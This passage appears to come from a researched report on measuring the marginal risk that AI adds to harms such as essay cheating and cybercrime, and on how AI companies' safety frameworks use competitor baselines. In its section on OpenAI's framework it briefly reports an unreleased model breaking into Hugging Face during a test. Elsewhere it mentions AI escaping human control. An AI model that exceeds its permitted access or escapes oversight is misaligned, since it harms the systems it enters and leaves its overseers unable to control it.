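Jackson and colleagues propose representing these connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors affect which, with probabilities attached. The network is more realistic but requires many more estimates. A yes-or-no outcome that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of factors. A standard network also can't include feedback, such as victims becoming more careful as attacks increase.

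Experts do not yet agree on which method is best. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who left open both that question and how to combine test results, past incidents and expert opinion.

### Checking against observed harm

An estimate like this can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, the model should be reviewed.

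Such a check needs reliable yearly figures. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, while an estimate that Anterola and colleagues use puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figures differ partly because the larger one covers more countries and includes spending on defense, but also because many victims never report the crime. If the total is this uncertain, damage could double without anyone being sure it had.

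Insurance claims are more precise, though they cover only insured companies. The insurer Resilience reports in *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) that AI was making old methods such as phishing much more effective in the first half of 2026, but had not created a new category of losses. None of its claims came from the most striking AI attacks of that period, which included a ransomware operation that ran with no human operator. These findings fit better with a model in which AI raises the success rate of familiar attacks than with one in which it mostly enables new ones.

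Counts of AI incidents are harder to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that AI use is growing substantially faster than incidents, but its incident index combines real harm with attempts that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits. Total harm can also rise while the rate of incidents per use falls. If use grows tenfold and incidents triple, the rate falls by 70 percent.

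### An estimate for essays

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of students now submit work that isn't theirs. Newton's review gives two possible baselines, the historic average of 3.5 percent and the average of 15.7 percent in samples from 2014 on. The increase is 16.5 percentage points with the first baseline and 4.3 with the second, an almost fourfold difference.

An error in the baseline matters most when the baseline is close to the current total. A one-point error changes the larger estimate by about 6 percent and the smaller one by 23 percent.

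But counting students leaves out the other terms, so the next table adds them for a group of 1,000 students. The two essays per student and the 48 percent chance of passing come from the earlier evidence on the human market. Figures marked with an asterisk are illustrative.

| | Without AI, low baseline | Without AI, high baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who cheat | 35 | 157 | 200* |
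| Dishonest essays per student | 2 | 2 | 4* |
| Chance that an essay is good enough to pass | 48% | 48% | 80%* |
| Chance of escaping punishment | 100%* | 100%* | 84%* |
| Dishonest essays that succeed | 34 | 151 | 538 |

AI now adds 504 successful essays with the low baseline and 387 with the high one, a difference of only 30 percent. The baseline matters less because AI also increases the number of essays per student and the chance that each one passes. If students who use AI submit two dishonest essays each instead of four, the increase falls by more than half, to 235 with the low baseline and 118 with the high one.

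Repeating the calculation with different inputs is called sensitivity analysis, and it shows where better data would help most. Researchers could improve the estimate more by asking students how many essays they had AI write than by running another survey of how many have ever cheated.

A higher baseline makes AI look more harmful when analysts estimate its contribution as a multiple of existing harm. It has the opposite effect in the essay example, where we subtract the baseline from a separate estimate of current cheating. Anterola and colleagues use the first method, scaling their figures for AI-enabled cybercrime to the $500 billion total. Their calculations imply that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion of damage a year. The same method would give about $13 billion if existing damage were $100 billion, and about $133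 billion if it were $1 trillion. Their other inputs are also illustrative guesses, so this range shows how much the baseline matters but not how large the damage is likely to be.

### From dishonest essays to harm

A dishonest essay does most of its harm to society when it helps someone get a qualification they haven't earned. Suppose 80 percent of students are competent and pass, and the rest pass only if they cheat. If a tenth of the weaker students cheat, then out of every 100 students, 80 pass deservedly and 2 undeservedly, so the undeserved share of passes is 2 ÷ 82, or 2.4 percent. If eight-tenths of the weaker students cheat, the undeserved share is 16 ÷ 96, or 16.7 percent.

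Cheating among the weaker students has risen eightfold and the undeserved share of passes about sevenfold, so the harm rises almost in proportion to the cheating. This calculation has no threshold at which a little more cheating suddenly makes the qualification worthless.

The result depends on who cheats. If 200 of 1,000 students cheat and cheating is equally common among strong and weak students, 40 of the cheaters are weak, and 4.8 percent of passes are undeserved. If all 200 cheaters are weak, 20 percent of passes are undeserved. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues' finding on test scores is some evidence against the higher figure. Strong students who cheat also learn less, but their passes mislead employers less.

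Harm jumps suddenly when institutions react. If a university stops trusting take-home essays and abandons them, every student, including those who never cheated, loses whatever they would have learned by writing them. If employers stop trusting the degree, honest graduates also lose part of its value.

An estimate should include a separate term for the possibility that the university abandons the essay. For example, if each undeserved pass counts as one unit of harm and AI increases the number of such passes among 1,000 students from 20 to 160, that adds 140 units. If abandoning the essay would do 500 units of harm, after subtracting the cheating it prevents, and AI raises the chance of this from 5 to 50 percent, that adds another 225 units of expected harm, more than the additional undeserved passes do. If the university has a good replacement, such as a supervised exam that tests the same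 skills, the harm from abandoning the essay could be much smaller, or there could even be a net benefit.

Phishing can cause a similar jump. Each fraud harms one victim, but if customers stop trusting any email from their bank, they all lose a convenient way to communicate with it.

### When the harm is rare and catastrophic

Suppose AI raises the yearly probability of an attack that kills thousands of people from 1 to 3 percent. Expected harm triples, but the chance of ten years without such an attack falls only from 90 to 74 percent. A decade without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence about whether AI had made one more likely.

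Past frequency is a poor guide to the baseline for the same reason. If a kind of attack has never happened in 50 years, we can be fairly confident its yearly probability was below about 6 percent, but it could have been 5 percent or one in a million. This upper limit also assumes conditions stayed the same, and a new technology can change them.

Engineers in other fields deal with this by breaking a rare disaster into events that are easier to study. Jackson and colleagues cite the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as an example. It estimated the chance of a nuclear accident from the failure rates of the parts and safety systems that would all have to fail. The same approach could work for biological attacks, but people, unlike reactor parts, choose their actions in response to obstacles. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was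 too limited to support a figure.

Another option is to ask experts about the whole event. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the chance that a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. Their median estimate of total worm damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts had little evidence to go on.

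How analysts combine such opinions can matter as much as the opinions themselves. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a tenth puts it at 10 percent, the median is 0.1 percent but the average is about 1.1 percent. If we trust all ten equally, expected harm depends on the average, so the tenth expert's opinion raises it about elevenfold. Leaving that expert out because the others disagree could hide most of the risk, but including them makes the estimate depend almost entirely on one opinion.

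Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and recommend modeling those events separately. Hired help is rarely available for deliberate attacks on that scale, and the largest uncertainties about such attacks are how many groups would try and how likely those groups are to succeed with AI.

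## Where comparison with a baseline misleads

An estimate of marginal risk can use correct numbers and still lead to a bad decision, because the result depends on which baseline the analyst subtracts. Some common baselines make a large rise in harm look small, and others are out of date.

### A baseline that moves

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found that the companies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. A pre-AI baseline stays roughly constant, but a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it can rise with every release. Each new model may then look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

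Suppose that without AI the chance of some kind of attack is 0.1 percent a year, and that companies may release any model that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. In one year, six companies release four models each, and every model raises it by the full tenth.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
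| 1st | 10% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 6th | 10% | 0.18% | 77% |
| 12th | 10% | 0.31% | 214% |
| 24th | 10% | 0.98% | 885% |

After a year the chance of an attack is almost ten times what it was, and no company has broken the rule.

The problem arises partly because the limit is a percentage of the existing risk. The 24th release adds about 0.09 percentage points, nine times as much as the first, because it adds a tenth of a larger risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms instead. If each release could add at most 0.01 percentage points, the chance after 24 releases would be at most 0.34 percent, which is much better but still more than three times the original risk.

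Another weakness of any limit on single releases is that a company can stay under it by moving at the same speed in smaller steps, as *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. Increases from different companies also add up. If ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the total goes up by about 10 percent.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. It objects most to companies that justify releasing a downloadable model by comparing it with their previous one. A model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so each release permanently raises the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual build-up "risk creep". The Forum's warning carries some weight because its members include the companies that would benefit from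 a more lenient baseline.

The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline permanently at some date, such as 2023. One of the Frontier Model Forum's two objections is that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. This is true of essays, whose prices on Fiverr fell by about four-fifths in the two years to 2018. But it is a reason to project the pre-AI world forward, which is hard but possible, rather than to add AI to the baseline.

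The other objection is that a company that sticks to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful competitors, and can't keep to it without rules for the whole industry. This may well limit what a company can do, but it doesn't change how much risk there is. A company loses little by publishing the comparison with 2023, even if it then decides it can't act on it alone.

A post-AI baseline is still the right one for some decisions. A company that wants to know whether releasing a particular model will change anything has to consider what people can already use. But the answer doesn't measure how dangerous AI has become. Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

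A limit on the total across releases would work where limits on single releases fail. If the limit in the example were 0.3 percent, the twelfth release would break it. But somebody would have to keep track of the total and have the power to stop whichever company came twelfth.

### A baseline that disappears

AI has taken most of the work away from Kenya's essay writers, so comparing a new model with a hired writer now describes a market that has mostly disappeared. Before ChatGPT, it made little difference whether an analyst asked what AI would change or what would happen without it, but now the answers can differ widely. The table uses the invented example from the start, in which 1,000 students hand in 30 dishonest essays without chatbots and 105 with them. The other figures are also invented.

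| Question | Dishonest essays in the comparison | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| What has AI changed since 2022? | 30, if AI had never arrived | 75 |
| What would change next term if all AI vanished? | Perhaps 15, perhaps 50 | 90 or 55 |
| What does the newest chatbot add? | 103, with older chatbots | 2 |

The middle row is a range because withdrawing AI would have two opposite effects on cheating, and nobody knows which would be larger. Many writers have left the trade, so students would have trouble hiring one, and cheating might fall below its old level. But students who had used chatbots for three years might have less practice at writing and be more desperate for help.

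The human market would probably recover somewhat, since Kenyan writers often trained friends and relatives and could do so again once orders returned. Recovery would take longer in a trade that requires years of training. If AI replaced the junior programmers who write criminals' malware, there might eventually be few experienced ones left to hire.

If AI were withdrawn, defenses would also take time to change back. A university that had replaced take-home essays with supervised exams would not bring the essays back immediately, and until it did, students would have fewer essays to cheat on than in 2022. Nobody could withdraw AI completely anyway, because some students would still have models on their own computers.

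The disappearance of the human market can distort estimates in either direction. If analysts use today's human market as the baseline, the number they subtract might fall from 30 to 10 as writers give up. AI's marginal risk would then rise from 75 to 95 even if the number of dishonest essays stayed the same, and the AI company could fairly object. But if the company still used the essay mills of 2022 as the baseline in 2030, it would be excusing its product by comparing it with a service that few of its users could remember.

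Data on the old contract cheating market are still the best evidence for the question in the top row, what AI has done to universities, because they are the last measurements that AI hadn't affected. Analysts who use them should state their date and allow for how the market was already changing.

### A competitor as the baseline

Williams and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that AI companies had published by October 2025 to explain how they will manage the most serious risks. At least 6 of the 13 organizations with a framework referred, directly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The idea is that a company can relax its safeguards without making the world much more dangerous if somebody else has released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

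This use of marginal risk is unusual. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to let it cut back on safety because another airline has caused more deaths. Other industries do use marginal risk, and European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones.

To use the argument honestly, a company has to establish that the other model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. All of this is difficult. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether even its own model needed them. Companies also keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates that model's safeguards will relax its own when it shouldn't,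 and commercial pressure encourages both errors.

Even with perfect information, the total risk of misuse would stay the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three:

- Bad actors know about the competitor's riskier model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

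Suppose 100 people want help with a crime, and a competitor's model would help any of them. Only 60 know this, and 20 of those can't get the model to run, so it helps 40. If a better-known company then drops its safeguards because an equally dangerous model is already available, all 100 can get help, more than twice as many as before, even though the company was right about the competitor's model. Some people who would fail with either model alone might also succeed by using one for planning and the other for writing code.

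The same conditions apply to the argument that people could already be hired:

| Condition | Essay writer | Hacker for hire | Specialist in mass-casualty weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know where to find one | Mostly, through a simple search | Some do, on criminal forums | Rarely |
| They can easily use one instead of AI | Only with money, a way to pay and some trust | For standard attacks, if the seller is honest | Almost never |
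| They gain nothing from using both | No, since writers now disguise AI text | Probably not, since hackers also use AI | Probably not |

Essays come closest to meeting the conditions, but even for essays only the first condition mostly holds. Many of the online learners in Australia had no classmates to ask and apparently didn't turn to an essay mill instead. For students like them, a chatbot adds much more than you would expect from a list of available ghostwriters.

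Some risks increase even if all three conditions hold. The number of people who get dangerous medical advice from chatbots depends on how many use a careless one, so a second company that releases a careless chatbot adds victims. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2 percent. Murray and colleagues note that there is no real baseline for loss of control, because it can't happen without AI.

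The problem gets worse if companies also take into account the risk they expect from competitors' future systems. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, each might then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

Still, the argument is sometimes right. If a model is free to download, well known, easy to run and just as capable, then blocking the same answers in other models achieves little and inconveniences people with honest questions. The companies also argue more broadly that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones will take the lead.

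### Competitor clauses in the companies' frameworks

Anthropic has made this broader defense the basis of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company states that it can't commit to following the recommendations alone.

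The policy now has rules for arguments from marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic decides that the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

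Anthropic also promises to delay its most capable models when it is clearly in the lead and can't yet make a strong case that they are safe, or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it hasn't matched. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is where a company is most tempted to argue from marginal risk. In that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

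People disagree about how much this changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the new version, argues that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on LessWrong replies that the old text read like a promise that didn't depend on other companies, which is very different from one that does. Both can be right, because a company that keeps the right to change its promise has made a weaker promise than readers may have thought, and it weakens the promise further when it uses that right.

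OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) sets stricter conditions on paper. Under its section on marginal risk, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards when another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, but only if OpenAI can rigorously confirm the facts and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. Requiring stronger safeguards than the other developer's limits how far one careless company can lower OpenAI's standards, but it doesn't limit how far two companies could lower each other's by taking turns.

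These terms may not last. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May, but in August it announced a rewrite. Constantin (2026) gives two reasons in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level for hacking ability. Comparison with competitors would not have helped with the break-in, because the risk came from OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

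Google has both loosened and tightened its framework. Williams and colleagues found that in February 2025 it made adopting some protocols conditional on other companies adopting them too. It removed that condition in September 2025, but kept a provision that it might adjust a model's security if public models with weaker security were at least as capable. It revised the framework again in September 2026. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) reports that the changes included stronger security for three kinds of dangerous capability and new tiers to track models before they reach some of Google's main thresholds.

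Meta's framework of February 2025 has the most demanding test. A model reaches the framework's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release models that can each help a terrorist make the same weapon. If either company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use the other one, so neither model would reach the threshold. A model would also miss the threshold if the terrorist could have recruited a human specialist instead. The wording allows this result, though a sensible assessor would presumably avoid it, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

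### Whether "someone else would have done it" is an excuse

If two equally good chatbots are available, students who lose one will use the other, so each company can truthfully report that its own chatbot adds nothing to cheating. The marginal risks of the two products then add up to zero, even though together the chatbots add 75 dishonest essays in the worked example.

The Kenyan writers could also have argued that if they refused an order, someone else would write the essay. With tens of thousands of people competing for orders, they would almost always have been right, but most people still wouldn't accept this as an excuse.

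*Marginal risk is BS* makes a similar point about AI companies. It describes a hypothetical laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month. If the laboratory learns that another one is just as careless, its own behavior is still unacceptable. According to the post, "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for putting everybody's lives at risk.

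This example is less of a problem for marginal risk than it seems. Together, two careless laboratories have nearly a 2 percent chance of starting a pandemic each month, so the second one's marginal risk is almost as large as if it were the only one. Anyone who calculated the risk correctly would condemn both. Marginal risk is harder to apply when the harm would happen anyway.

Williams and colleagues give an example from liability law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can correctly say that the worker would have developed the cancer without it. Even if three of the five had protected the worker, exposure at the other two would have caused the cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable for failing to protect the worker, setting aside the usual test of whether the harm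 would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct.

In the same way, courts might hold an AI company liable for harm that several models contributed to. Williams and colleagues add that a company may be in a particularly weak position if it introduces a safeguard and later relaxes it because a competitor has none. The company can't easily claim that it didn't foresee a risk it had already tried to prevent.

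The replies to *Marginal risk is BS* show how much total and marginal risk can differ. The post argued that because there are only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth to a third of the total. One commenter responded with a model of three developers, each with an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). The first to succeed has a 10 percent chance of making it safe, and if none succeeds, there is no catastrophe.

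| Developers | Chance that somebody succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than 3 points to a total of 89. The post's author accepted that the original argument was too simple, and noted that it works better when the risks are smaller. If each developer had only a 1 percent chance of success, the third would add almost exactly a third of the total. So each developer can more easily call its own contribution negligible when the total risk is higher.

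The Shapley value, a method from economics, divides a joint effect like this by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could have arrived. Each of the three developers in the model comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets a third of the total, or about 30 points. Each of the two equal chatbots gets 37.5 of the 75 essays. The shares always add up to the total, which makes them useful for dividing blame or costs. But they don't predict what would happen if one developer left, so they can't be used to decide whether leaving would help.

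Another commenter objected that nobody justifies work on advanced AI by claiming to add only a little risk, and that people do it because they think they will improve the odds of a good outcome. The post's author replied that the criticism was of marginal risk as an official standard, not of anyone's private reasons. The distinction seems fair because a standard applies to every company, including those that have no hope of improving the odds.

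An estimate of the risk that one company adds assumes that other companies' behavior is fixed. Under that assumption, a defender of marginal risk can also argue that a safeguard protects nobody if criminals avoid it by using another model, and that the company might have done more good by spending the money elsewhere. This is a good argument about how to spend a safety budget, but it leaves out what companies could do together. If three companies each keep a dangerous product on sale because the other two do, each is right that withdrawing alone would not remove the risk, but all three could remove it by withdrawing together. Analysts should therefore also estimate what would happen if every company followed the same policy.

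### When existing harm makes new harm look minor

A percentage increase over a baseline can mislead because it doesn't show how much harm was added. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs roughly $500 billion a year worldwide. An AI system that added $10 billion would raise this by only 2 percent. If AI doubled the cost of another crime from $10 million to $20 million a year, the increase would be 100 percent, but the added cost would be a thousandth as large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the same point by observing that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

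A large baseline also makes the added harm hard to detect. The total cost of cybercrime is so uncertain that a company could add $10 billion to it and truthfully report no measurable increase, so such a report would be very little evidence that the added harm was small.

People may also treat the existing level of harm as acceptable because it exists. Risk managers in established fields normally use explicit methods to decide how much risk is tolerable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They distinguish the risk before any protective measures from the risk that remains afterwards, and can compare the remaining risk with the tolerable level. Marginal risk is instead measured against the risk that already exists. If that existing risk is too high, an AI system can pass the test and still leave society with more risk than it should accept.

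Suppose students bought 300 of every 1,000 essays before AI, and a chatbot raised the number of dishonest essays to 310. The marginal risk of 10 is small, but nearly a third of the essays would be worthless as evidence of what students know. The university would have good reason to change how it assesses students, regardless of how many dishonest essays the chatbot added. It would need the baseline, though, to know that banning the chatbot would still leave at least 300 dishonest essays.

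### What assessors lose without a baseline

Without a baseline, people would blame AI for all 100 chatbot essays in the worked example, including the 25 that only replaced other cheating. They could also mistake other trends for effects of AI. If online fraud doubled because criminals had found a better way to launder money, people could attribute the increase to chatbots even if the criminals hadn't used them.

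The more practical danger is that they will choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose a university must choose between two measures against the 105 dishonest essays. It could get chatbot providers to refuse requests that look like assignments, which would stop 80 of the 100 chatbot essays. Or it could interview students about their work, which would stop 60 percent of dishonest essays, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

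| | Refusals by chatbots | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot essays stopped | 80 | 60 |
| Essays by paid writers stopped | 0 | 3 |
| Students who go back to paid writers or friends | 20 | 0 |
| Net reduction in dishonest essays | 60 | 63 |

Refusals are slightly worse than interviews overall, although they look a third better when only AI misuse is counted. A quarter of the chatbot users would otherwise have turned to another person, and some would do so again if the chatbot refused. But if the human market has shrunk until only 5 of them can find somebody, refusals achieve a net reduction of 75 and are the better choice. An analyst needs a current baseline to choose between these measures, because an outdated one gives the wrong answer.

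Refusals also mean that students who want honest help get less of it, which the table doesn't show. That loss is harder to justify when the same help is available elsewhere.

A comparison also involves some scrutiny of the alternative. Chen and colleagues point out that organizations often treat their long-standing processes as safe by convention. An AI system then has to be shown to meet a standard that nobody has checked whether people meet.

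These are good reasons to measure marginal risk for harms that already exist. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring it only for such harms, not for risks that AI creates, such as AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. The baseline for a new risk is zero, so the marginal risk of AI as a whole equals the absolute risk.

### What a report on marginal risk should include

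Most of the errors above are possible only when a report gives a single number without explaining where it came from. For the worked example, a better report would contain at least the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline and date | No generative AI, based on 2022 and projected to 2026 |
| Who could be hired | Essay writers, at roughly $6 to $33 per 1,000 words |
| Who would help for free | Friends and classmates |
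| Harm under the baseline | 30 dishonest essays per 1,000 students |
| Absolute risk with AI | 105 |
| Marginal risk of all AI | 75 |
| Marginal risk of the newest chatbot | 2 |

The newest chatbot's 2 essays would be relevant to a decision about releasing it, and the 75 essays would be relevant to a decision about regulating AI. The university has to deal with all 105. Each figure should also have a range, which the table omits.

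The entry for who could be hired needs the most care in reports on more serious misuse. The control group in an experiment usually works without human help, so a report based on an experiment should state that no participant could hire an expert, and then estimate how many real offenders could.

One threshold in Anthropic's current policy defines its baseline in unusual detail. It covers AI that could help a team develop new chemical or biological weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Notes to the policy describe a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programs, and put the number of specialists in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means in a world with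 only the best AI models of 2023.

This definition avoids two of the problems above. Its baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases a model, and it specifies whom the AI would replace. But it doesn't include how likely such a team would be to find a willing specialist. If one team in a hundred could find one, a model that fully replaced the specialist would give the other 99 help they couldn't have hired.
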